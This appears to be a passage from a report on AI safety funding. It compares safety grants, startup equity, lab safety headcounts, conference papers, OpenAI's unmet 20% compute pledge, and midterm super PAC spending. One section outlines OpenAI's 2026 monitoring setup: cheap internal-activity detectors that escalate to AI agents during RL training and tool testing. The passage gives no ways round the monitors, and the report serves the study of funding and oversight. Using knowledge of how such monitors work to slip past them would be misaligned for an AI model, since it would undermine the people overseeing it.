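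| LMArena | $150m | Evaluation of models |
| WitnessAI | $58m | Monitoring of AI in use |
| JetStream Security | $34m | Management of AI risk for companies |
| Fiddler AI | $30m | Monitoring and governance |
| AIM Intelligence | $7m | Deliberate attacks to find weaknesses |
| OpenBox AI | $5m | Management of AI risk for companies |
| Galtea | $3.2m | Evaluation of models |
| Skipr | $2m | Management of AI risk for companies |

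Goodfire has the clearest claim to be mission-driven, because its main work is interpretability, which safety funders also support. LMArena lets people compare models and vote for the better answer, which helps buyers and developers at least as much as it reduces serious harm. Most of the others help companies control the AI systems they use. That may well make AI safer, but an ordinary software company with no public aim could sell the same products.

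Investors are clearly willing to fund this kind of safety. The 2025 total of $626 million is slightly more than the $566 million that Manifund's thirteen funders gave that year. Help Net Security reports that AI security made up more than a third of all cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026, and that most of those companies were working on securing agents. But customers are buying protection from leaks, fraud and faulty software. There is less reason to expect a market for research on risks that fall mainly on people outside the company paying for it.

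Reasoning tools attract smaller sums. The research assistant Elicit raised $22 million in February 2025 in a round led by two venture firms, Spark Capital and Footwork. That round nearly equals the highest estimate ($26 million) of a year's grants for reasoning tools, and is about 0.009% of the OECD's total for AI in 2025.

A deal database can miss smaller amounts of support for mission-driven startups. Donors on Lightcone Commons awarded Manifold Markets $275,000 as a grant, so a list of equity rounds would leave it out. A careless search might instead find a different Manifold, which raised $8 million for security software and is on New Market Pitch's list of agent companies. Funding labels can also be misleading. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, offers "pre-seed", "seed" and "scale" funding of $200,000 to over $200 million. Those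 are names of venture stages, but a payment may well be a grant.

### Who invests in them

Most of the money comes from ordinary venture firms. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large general investor, took part in three of the nine rounds (Goodfire, LMArena and Fiddler AI). Mozilla Ventures, the investment arm of the group behind the Firefox browser, took part in two (Fiddler AI and Galtea).

Investors who specialise in safety make much smaller investments. Halcyon Futures' usual maximum of $5 million would be 3% of a round the size of Goodfire's. Manifund reports that Macroscopic also makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest, but gives no total.

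If a specialist mission-driven investor puts $5 million into a $150 million round, counting by company gives $150 million of mission-driven money, while counting by investor gives $5 million. The first figure is how much the company can spend on its work. The second is closer to what someone paid because of the mission, so it is the better one to add to grants. It is rarely available, though, because companies usually announce the size of a round and the names of the investors but not how much each one paid.

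### Coefficient Giving's shares for a malaria charity

Unusually, Coefficient Giving by default donates the shares from its investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that Coefficient does this because it also funds work on AI policy and wants that work to be independent of any financial interest in companies the policies would affect. Coefficient says grants will remain its main way of giving.

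If Coefficient pays $20 million for shares in a safety startup, the startup has $20 million to spend, and the malaria charity has shares that it might eventually sell for $60 million or that might become worthless. Coefficient has made only one payment, so the right entry under AI safety is $20 million on the day of the purchase. Any money the charity receives from selling the shares is for bed nets and belongs in a different total.

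For the safety budget, the purchase is close to a grant. Any gain goes to preventing malaria, so the budget never gets its money back even if the company does well, whereas an ordinary investor could put the proceeds into another company.

The arrangement removes Coefficient's direct financial interest, but Coefficient may keep an indirect one. It also gives large sums to charities that GiveWell recommends, which have long included the Against Malaria Foundation. If the donated shares rose in value, the charity would need less from other donors, possibly including Coefficient. GiveWell calls this displacement "funging". Coefficient's interest would still be much weaker than if it owned the shares.

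The sums could soon be large for this small field. The charity says a grant it received in August 2026 is the largest Coefficient has ever given it, though the value of the shares is uncertain. Even $200 million, the low end of the hundreds of millions that Coefficient expects by the end of 2027, would be about a third of what New Market Pitch counted for all AI safety companies in 2025. However, part of Coefficient's money will go to biosecurity companies.

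### Whether the laboratories count

The largest disagreement is over companies that build advanced AI and say they do so for a public aim. Each row in the table below adds one or more companies to those in the row before. The final column subtracts the mission-driven total from CB Insights' $495.5 billion of AI venture investment, then divides the result by the mission-driven total. The figures for the nine safety companies run only to May, while the others are the known sums for January to September.

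| Companies counted as mission-driven | Total raised in 2026 | Other AI venture dollars for each mission-driven dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $0.15bn | 3,300 |
| All nine safety companies | $0.44bn | 1,100 |
| Adding humans& | $0.92bn | 540 |
| Adding Safe Superintelligence | $5.9bn | 83 |
| Adding Anthropic | $101bn | 4 |
| Adding OpenAI | $233bn | 1 |

So the same investments can support a funding ratio of over 3,000 to 1 or about 1 to 1. Better databases wouldn't settle which ratio to use, because the funding rounds aren't in dispute.

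The case for including Anthropic is that its founders left OpenAI to start a lab with safety as a central purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public aim alongside profit. It employs safety researchers, publishes their work and helps fund the Alignment Project. Its supporters also argue that safety research needs access to the most advanced models, so the cost of building them is partly a cost of that research.

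However, Anthropic sells AI models in competition with OpenAI and Google, and it spends much of the money it raises on computing. An investor who cares nothing about safety could have bought the same shares for the same price. Some people in AI safety go further and argue that another strong laboratory speeds up a dangerous race. If they are right, counting Anthropic's funding as safety money would mean counting money that makes AI more dangerous as money that makes it safer.

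Anthropic's safety spending can't be counted separately because no figure has been published. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is closer to 1% or 0.1% of the money Anthropic raised in 2026. At 1%, it would be $950 million, about as much as safety groups will probably receive from Manifund's thirteen funders that year. At 0.1%, it would be $95 million, similar to the identifiable public money in Britain and the United States. Staff may also disagree about which work is safety and which is product development.

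When Safe Superintelligence started in 2024, its founders said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people), and would sell nothing until it had built one. It therefore faces less pressure from customers than Anthropic does. However, its product would be more powerful than any existing AI system, and the company has published little that would let outsiders judge whether its approach is safe. Investors who put in $5 billion in a single quarter also presumably expect a return. The company's stated aim is clear, but there is less evidence of how it uses the money than there is for Anthropic.

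humans& is much smaller and fits another part of the comparison. It raised $480 million in January 2026, in its first round, from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, and says that it wants to build AI that strengthens people and helps them work together. If its products do leave people in charge, this would be one of the largest investments in augmentation so far, more than 18 times the highest estimate for annual grants to reasoning tools. Counting it as safety funding would be harder to justify, since helping people work together is not the same aim as preventing serious harm. A first round also pays mostly for plans, and a company under pressure to earn money could easily turn to agents that work alone.

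OpenAI is a useful test of any rule for deciding which companies count as mission-driven. Its stated mission is that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, and a nonprofit owns a large part of it. Anyone who counts Anthropic because of its stated aim and legal form needs a reason to leave OpenAI out. A rule could separate the two companies by how they behave, but careful people may judge that behaviour differently.

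A stricter rule would classify each company by what it mainly spends the money on. Under that rule, Goodfire counts because its business is interpretability, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence belong with commercial investment because most of their money goes into building more capable models. The rule undercounts safety research inside the laboratories, perhaps by a lot. But it keeps a few enormous rounds from dominating the comparison, and readers who disagree with it can add the laboratories back using the table.

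## Counts of people, papers and computing time

Investment records include very little of the safety work that AI laboratories do themselves. Counts of staff, research papers and computing time cover some of it, and by these counts the gap between safety and the rest of AI looks much smaller than it does in dollars. In 2025 the four cloud companies spent about $720 on capital for each dollar that Manifund's thirteen safety funders gave. But four leading laboratories have about 28 other employees for each person in a safety role, and two major machine learning conferences accepted 11 other papers for each safety paper in 2026.

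Counting people or papers avoids several problems with comparing funding. A laboratory may pay a researcher several times what a university would, but each researcher still counts as one person. Counts also don't depend on whether a grant has been paid or only promised, or on how many years a server lasts. Their main disadvantage is that they treat unequal things as equal, so a student's first paper counts as much as one that changes the field.

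### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, respectively.

McAleese listed every organisation he could find and estimated each one's size from its team page, LinkedIn and publications. He calls the final numbers intuitive guesses. The technical list has 67 active organisations with an average of nine people each.

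His two estimates for technical research imply growth of 26% a year, but part of that comes from counting organisations he had missed in 2022. A trend line through his new data gives 21%. This method understates growth because it assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010, which makes the early field look too large. The true rate is probably not far from 21–26%. For non-technical work the two methods give about 70% and 30%, so its growth is much less certain.

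The total is probably too low. McAleese counts 50 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, while the British government reports over 100. A commenter on McAleese's post thought he had missed dozens of organisations. Another noted that his figures for past years had risen between the two counts, and suggested he might be missing a third to a half of the technical field, which would put the true number at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that his change of method explains some of the rise in the figures for past years.

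### Safety staff inside the laboratories

McAleese's figures for the laboratories are especially low. He counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus ten governance staff each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He included only teams that appeared to work full time on safety and acknowledges that many other employees may work on it some of the time.

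A broader count gives more than three times as many people. When the laboratories refused to provide staff numbers, the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4% of the workforce, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of Olson's March 2026 column.

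Glass.ai deliberately used a wide definition that included people who secure AI systems or protect users' mental health, temporary fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. It found 119 people at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure. Anthropic said the count "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that all its key teams do safety work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three companies gave a better number.

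Reorganisations make it even harder for outsiders to count staff. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had spread its work on preparedness for catastrophic risks across several teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Outsiders can count a named team's members, but not the hours that engineers on other teams spend on evaluations.

None of the four laboratories has published a dollar budget for safety. Assuming each of the 373 people Glass.ai counted costs $500,000 to $1 million a year, the four would spend roughly $190–370 million a year on safety staff. This spending, which does not appear in grant lists, would equal a third to two-thirds of what the thirteen safety funders gave in 2025, even without computing costs.

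### Researchers who work on capabilities

Estimates of how many people make AI more capable are much less reliable. The 11,000 employees in Glass.ai's count include lawyers, salespeople and support staff. If half of those outside safety did research or engineering, the four laboratories would have about 14 of these researchers and engineers for each person in safety. The count also leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese laboratories and most universities.

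A commenter on McAleese's post inferred that the capabilities workforce is growing by 30–40% a year, somewhat faster than technical safety research. The commenter's evidence was that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the number of machine learning papers doubles about every two years. These figures cover whole companies and a whole academic field, so they don't show how fast capabilities research itself is growing.

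### The share of papers that concern safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research worldwide, has the widest count of publications. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

ETO wrote its own definition of the field because it found no authoritative journal or standard category. The definition is very broad, covering safety, security and related concerns, and ETO trained a machine learning model to find articles that match it. The model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. It searches only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it misses work that appears solely in Chinese. It also misses any work that companies keep private.

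The 45,000 articles average 7,500 a year, which is more than 12 for each technical researcher in McAleese's 2025 count. Most of the authors must therefore be people he doesn't count, such as academics who occasionally write about safety.

Newer data from ETO cover 2019 to 2024 and imply a total of about 56,000 articles. Of these, 11,829 have authors at American organisations, fewer than the roughly 13,500 implied by the earlier release, even though the new period replaces 2018 with 2024. American safety research is unlikely to have shrunk, so ETO probably changed its classifier or its data. Combining the two releases into one series would therefore give a misleading trend.

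A narrower and more recent count covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, separating AI safety from related subjects such as fairness and truthfulness. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

| Year | Safety papers | Safety share | All accepted papers |
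|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 so far | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The overall share for 2019 to 2023 was just under 1%, about half of ETO's figure. ETO used a broader definition and a much larger pool of articles, so a difference of that size is unsurprising. Most of the growth came after 2023, so ETO's 2% is probably out of date.

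Counts of conference papers reflect some kinds of safety work much better than others. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are on interpretability and only nine are on AI control. Yet Redwood Research, which specialises in control, has received a two-year grant of over $70 million. Much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts, which the conference count excludes.

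The same project searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for safety organisations and funders. It found a link in 150 (about 16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve, compared with five of nine from 2019. The search misses some links, perhaps a tenth of those to organisations, but most published safety research now seems to come from people outside the groups that safety funders support. University budgets, general science grants and companies presumably pay for much of this research, so a list of safety grants would not include it.

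Publications are a poor guide to priorities inside a laboratory. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers from their titles. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and clearly fallen at Anthropic. But a commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website, which Finke had not included. Another said that laboratories often publish safety research but rarely publish work that improves their best models. If so, a company could publish mostly safety papers while spending most of its effort on capabilities.

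### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *Compute* means the computing power of the company's chips.

Six people familiar with the team's work said that it never received anything close to that share in OpenAI's quarterly allocations, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). OpenAI did not comment. In May 2024 it disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Tech Brew later cited a *New Yorker* report that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

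The promise was vague enough to allow very different amounts. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew tenfold, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 5% of the 2023 amount each year, which would be only 0.5% of the new total.

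### OpenAI's monitoring in 2026

OpenAI gave the same percentage for a different quantity in August 2026, when it said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is 20% on top of the computing being monitored, and that the amount depends heavily on the task. It is not 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers.

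The monitoring starts with detectors that use little computing power and examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token. When they detect suspicious activity, they pass the case to specialised AI agents, and then to more capable ones if necessary. OpenAI requires monitoring when it trains its stronger models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and when it tests them with software tools. It also monitors all use of its newest model, Astra.

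The system uses 20 units of computing for every 100 it monitors, so monitoring takes a sixth of the combined 120. If the system covered half of OpenAI's other computing, monitoring would take about 9% of the company's total. OpenAI's statement does not include how much computing the system covers, so monitoring's share of the total could be much higher or lower.

Monitoring could still cost a very large amount compared with grants. If, for illustration, the monitored computing cost $5 billion a year, monitoring would add $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Monitoring doesn't count as AI safety funding, because it pays for running models more safely rather than learning how to make them safe. A company can therefore spend more on safe operation without adding safety researchers.

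OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on Astra for two weeks. A pause like this delays a company's work and may leave machines idle, but neither effect would appear in a safety budget.

### Computing power in universities and companies

Universities produce much of the published safety research. In ETO's newer data, eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588. Microsoft has 326. But universities have far less computing power than the companies that build the largest models.

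Nvidia's pledge of computing time to British safety researchers, some of it for three university groups, is worth an average of $50 million a year. Customers of Amazon's cloud division spent that much about every two and a half hours in the third quarter. Both figures are prices for using computers, so they are easier to compare than a gift of computing time and a company's capital spending. However, Amazon's cloud revenue also covers storage and ordinary business software, and one gift is weak evidence of the resources of universities in general.

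The disadvantage probably varies by subject. A small group can develop theory or study a small open model with modest equipment, but testing whether a method still works on the largest models requires a lot of computing power or a company's cooperation. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that even working inside a company doesn't guarantee access to that much computing power.

### How the counts compare with the money

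The final column below gives the amount of everything else for each unit of safety.

| Measure | Safety | Everything else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers at ICLR and ICML, 2026 | 999 | 10,980 | 11 |
| Staff at four laboratories, March 2026 | 373 | over 10,600 | 28 |
| AI articles in ETO's data, 2018–2023 | 45,000 | about 2.2 million | 49 |
| Computing power at OpenAI, 2023–24 | 1–2% (one team) | 98–99% | 49–99 |
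| Safety grants and cloud companies' capital spending, 2025 | $0.57bn | $410bn | 720 |

The gap is smallest for papers and people, largely because most of the commercial money in the last row is spent on chips and buildings, which a headcount leaves out. A headcount is a reasonable way to compare each side's labour, but it greatly understates the companies' advantage in any research that needs large experiments. The two lowest ratios are also the most likely to change with the definition of safety.

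Otherwise, the counts match the money well. Coefficient Giving provided most of the thirteen funders' money in 2025, and 120 of the conference papers credit it, while ten credit the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. McAleese also counts 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute and ten at its American counterpart, which is close to the eight-to-one ratio of their budgets, although he seems to undercount the British staff.

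Grants rose about fivefold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's count of people rose less than threefold. Grants per person therefore rose from about $275,000 to $515,000. These per-person figures are rough because companies and governments pay some of the people, and some of the grants cover several years.

The difference is much larger for some recent grants. McAleese lists ten people at Redwood in 2025, and Redwood's new funding averages over $35 million a year, or over $3.5 million per person. Redwood can spend some of that on computing, but it will probably have to hire many more people to use the rest.

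## Which sums can fairly be compared

In 2026 the four cloud companies plan to spend roughly 400 dollars on capital for each dollar that thirteen AI safety funders expect to give. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio compares money for chips and buildings with money for salaries, and spending with promised giving. Comparing more similar sums gives much lower ratios. In American election campaigns, where both sides buy the same thing, the safety-minded side appears to have spent slightly more than its opponents.

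### The headline ratio

The inputs come from the companies' accounts and forecasts and from Manifund's table of funders.

| Step | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | about $410bn | $720–740bn (midpoint $730bn) |
| Giving by thirteen safety funders | $0.566bn | $1.852bn expected |
| Capital dollars for each safety dollar | 724 | 394 |

Rounded, the ratio fell from 720 to 400 in a year. Capital spending rose by 78%, but expected giving more than tripled.

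It is uncertain how far the ratio fell, mainly because the 2026 grant figure is a forecast. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation account for about two-thirds of the increase in giving, and the foundation had published no list of its safety grants by November. Other forecasts have already changed. An earlier copy of Manifund's bulletin listed $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, and the current one lists $200 million. Restoring the old figure would lower the ratio to about 365, while using the more cautious grant total of $1.44 billion would raise it to about 510.

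The ratio might not have fallen. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but the grants that outsiders can identify total about $527 million. If Coefficient gave only that much and the other funders gave the cautious amounts, the ratio for 2026 would be about 755, slightly higher than in 2025. A fall still seems likely, because Coefficient's database runs late and its own forecast is probably more reliable. But the evidence for a fall is largely that one funder's forecast.

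Counting payments instead of promises gives higher ratios in both years. If Coefficient pays half of each year's reported commitments that year and half the next, and the other twelve funders immediately pay everything they expect to give, safety groups would have received about $420 million in 2025 and would receive about $1.5 billion in 2026. The ratio would then fall from about 980 to about 480, or by about 51%, slightly more than the 46% for promises. If the other funders gave only the cautious amounts, payments in 2026 would come to about $1.1 billion and the ratio to about 655, a fall of about a third. Comparing promises in 2025 with expected payments in 2026 would give ratios of 720 and 480, which would understate the fall on either measure.

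### Four tests of a fair comparison

A funding ratio is easiest to interpret if it passes four tests:

- Same period: both sums cover the same months.
- Same purpose: both sides are paying for progress on the same question, even if they want opposite answers.
- Same kind of spending: grants go with grants, equity with equity, and a year's labour with a year's labour.
- No dollar counted twice, either within one side's total or across both.

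The headline ratio passes the first test and nearly passes the last, since the possible overlaps among the thirteen funders are under 4% of their total. It does badly on the test of purpose, because Amazon's capital budget includes robots and satellites, and all the companies except Meta rent machines to customers who may not use them for AI.

It also fails the test on kind of spending, though this can be roughly corrected. If the companies' servers and buildings last as long as Alphabet's, their 2026 purchases will cost about $85–115 billion for each full year of use. That is about 85–115 times the $1 billion or so that safety groups will probably receive in 2026. This ratio understates the gap in the total resources each side uses in a year, because the companies also use machines they bought earlier.

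Leaving out government funding makes much less difference. Adding the $93 million of identifiable British and American public money to the expected grants lowers the headline ratio only from 394 to 375.

### One dollar from investor to data centre

Adding venture investment and capital spending, the two largest commercial sums, would give too high a total because the same dollar can be counted in both.

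When an investor pays a dollar for new shares in an AI laboratory, a deal database records a dollar of AI investment, which the laboratory then has to spend. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a wiki page of rough estimates that seem to describe OpenAI, attributes 20–25% of costs to computing for training, 25–30% to computing for serving users, 20–25% to staff, and 1–3% to safety and alignment.

Suppose the laboratory pays 50 cents of its dollar to a cloud company, which records the 50 cents as revenue. Suppose also that the cloud company spends 20 cents on electricity, staff and other running costs, and 30 cents on servers for a data centre.

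| Payment | Where it appears | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investor to laboratory | Deal database | $1.00 |
| Laboratory to cloud company | Cloud company's revenue | $0.50 |
| Cloud company to chip maker | Cloud company's capital expenditure | $0.30 |
| **Sum of the three records** | | **$1.80** |
| **New money from the investor** | | **$1.00** |

Adding only the investment and the capital expenditure still gives $1.30, because the 30 cents spent on servers was part of the investor's dollar.

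In practice, the cloud company usually buys the servers first, perhaps with borrowed money, and recovers the cost from several years of customers' bills. Subtracting one published total from another therefore doesn't give the overlap for a given year. The overlap could still be large. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $227 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If they spend 45–55% of that on computing, they will buy $100–125 billion worth, much of it on machines that some company has already recorded as capital expenditure.

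If the cloud company is also the investor, it pays a dollar for shares and gets 50 cents back as revenue. The deal database records the full dollar, and the cloud company's reported sales include the 50 cents it supplied.

For 2025, adding the OECD's $259 billion of AI venture investment to the $410 billion of capital spending would give a total about 1,180 times the size of safety grants, instead of 720 times for capital spending alone. It is better to count only one stage of the funding, using capital spending to compare how much computing capacity companies are building, or venture investment to compare which companies investors want to back.

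### Ratios from widest to narrowest

The table uses 2025 figures where possible, because that year's totals are complete. Mission-driven equity has no agreed definition, so the second row uses New Market Pitch's count of investment in companies that sell AI safety products. The staff figures are for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio | What it can support | What it cannot support |
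|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' capital spending to all safety grants, 2025 | $410bn ÷ $0.566bn | 720 | Companies spend vastly more on computing infrastructure than donors give for safety | Research on making AI more capable gets 720 times as much as safety research |
| AI venture investment to equity in AI safety companies, 2025 | $258.7bn ÷ $0.626bn | 410 | Very little AI investment goes to companies that specialise in safety | Investors pay for no safety work elsewhere, or safety companies are short of money |
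| Agent startups to reasoning-tool startups, January–June 2025 | almost $2bn ÷ $0.022bn | 90 | Specialised agent companies raised far more than one leading maker of a reasoning tool | Agents as a whole receive 90 times as much as augmentation tools |
| Other research staff to safety staff, four laboratories, March 2026 | about 5,300 ÷ 373 | 14 | Safety staff are a small minority of the laboratories' researchers | Safety teams get a fourteenth as much computing power or influence |

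The arithmetic in the first row is the most reliable. It doesn't depend on judging a company's motives, and even with the largest plausible corrections to the 2025 grant total, the figure stays between about 695 and 800. But the row is also the easiest to misuse, because none of the four companies discloses how much of its capital spending is for AI, let alone for research.

The second row compares equity with equity, so it passes the test of comparing the same kind of spending. But the ratio depends heavily on how much investors put into a few large laboratories. AI companies raised about $392 billion in the first half of 2026, and nine safety companies raised $439 million by May, a ratio of about 890. Without OpenAI and Anthropic in the larger figure, the ratio would be about 400. Counting the large laboratories as mission-driven instead would reduce it to between 1 and 4.

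The third row is the weakest because its denominator is a single round, the $22 million raised by the research assistant Elicit. A year later, the startup humans& raised $480 million. If its future products count as reasoning tools, the ratio for the first half of 2026 is about 7, using the $3.2 billion that specialised agent companies raised. Otherwise, no large round for reasoning tools is known for that period, so no meaningful ratio can be calculated. A change in the ratio from 90 to 7 is therefore not good evidence that the market for reasoning tools has been transformed.

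The 14 in the last row still depends on the assumption that half of the laboratories' other employees do research or engineering, and on a safety count that the laboratories dispute. This row is the best of the four for an argument about labour, because people on both sides are hired from the same pool and often work for the same employer.

### Political spending

Election spending is the clearest case in which both sides buy the same thing. Super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, pay for advertisements, mailings and text messages. A dollar buys roughly as much advertising for a candidate who wants AI regulation as for an opponent, so the sums can be compared without adjusting for chips or asset lives.

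Two networks provided most of the AI money in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The industry-backed Leading the Future therefore spent about 86 cents for each dollar spent by Public First, which favors AI safety. "Industry-backed" is a loose label because technology money pays for much of both networks. They differ in the policies they want rather than in their kind of donor.

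| What is counted | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | at least $54m | over $63m | 0.86 |
| One primary, New York's 12th District | over $8.1m | about $15m | 0.54 |
| Money raised | $125m | $80m | 1.6 |
| Midterm spending plus Meta's planned state spending | $119m | over $63m | 1.9 |

The New York race was a Democratic primary in June. Public First supported Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which is also the source of the sums in the table. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores,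 which is slightly less than Stan's figures imply. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

Totals for the whole campaign also differ. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined total of $117 million. The tracker leaves out state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. The networks' own totals may also include running costs and general advertising.

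The smaller total gives a similar balance between the sides. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. It then spent about $10 million on the general election. If those figures are complete, other groups, mostly Public First, spent about $42 million of the tracker's $79 million, so Leading the Future spent about $0.90 for every dollar they spent. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, also opposed industry-backed candidates and spent over $1 million on two races.

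The networks' fundraising totals suggest the opposite advantage. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports $125 million for Leading the Future and $80 million for Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Both figures overstate what was available for campaigning. Leading the Future ended with just over $20 million, which together with its known spending accounts for only about $75 million of the $125 million. Some of the rest may have been pledges, since Brockman withdrew from a planned $25 million gift after the Bores race.

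About half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave on the condition that the money not go to elections. If that condition covers all of Anthropic's gifts, about $40 million was left for campaigning, less than the $63 million Public First says it spent on the midterms. The network may have raised more money later, or the $63 million may include advocacy that was not formally for or against a candidate.

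Meta could shift the balance towards the industry. It planned to put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into another for state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The last row of the table adds both sums in full. Because they were plans made early in the year, not recorded spending, the ratio of 1.9 is an upper estimate for these groups.

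Elon Musk's donations are harder to classify by purpose. He gave $486 million to Republican candidates and committees (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*, 2026), and he runs SpaceX, which owns an AI laboratory. Adding his money to Leading the Future's would raise the ratio from 0.86 to almost 9. But he was supporting a party in an election decided largely by the economy and the president's record, and the donation figures don't link his money to AI policy. It belongs instead in a total for political giving by technology billionaires.

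Lobbying appears less balanced, though the records cover only one side well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

The three companies' filings add up to less than POGO's figure of $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million. It attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition from tax law and the other two use the one from lobbying law. The companies' figures therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the different definitions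 don't explain exactly where the other $1.7 million comes from.

Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These companies also lobby on subjects other than AI, so an AI total shouldn't include their whole lobbying budgets.

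There appears to be no published total for lobbying by safety groups, so it can't be expressed as a ratio to company lobbying. Company lobbying also doesn't all oppose safety rules, as POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this is inconsistent with the election figures. A fair lobbying ratio would have to sort spending by the policy each company asked for, which the dollar totals don't show.

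### Testing published ratios

Published ratios of AI spending to safety spending range from about 100:1 to 10,000:1. Most of the difference comes from which spending each ratio includes.

*Safety Spending at Scale*, another page of wiki estimates, puts investment in AI capabilities at 100 to 150 times safety spending. It divides more than $100 billion of investment by $0.7–1.25 billion of safety spending. The safety figure is unusually broad, with $400–700 million for the laboratories' internal safety work as well as money from donors, governments and universities. The investment figure is low for 2025, when four companies alone had capital spending of $410 billion. Dividing that sum by the page's own safety estimate gives a multiple of about 330 to 590.

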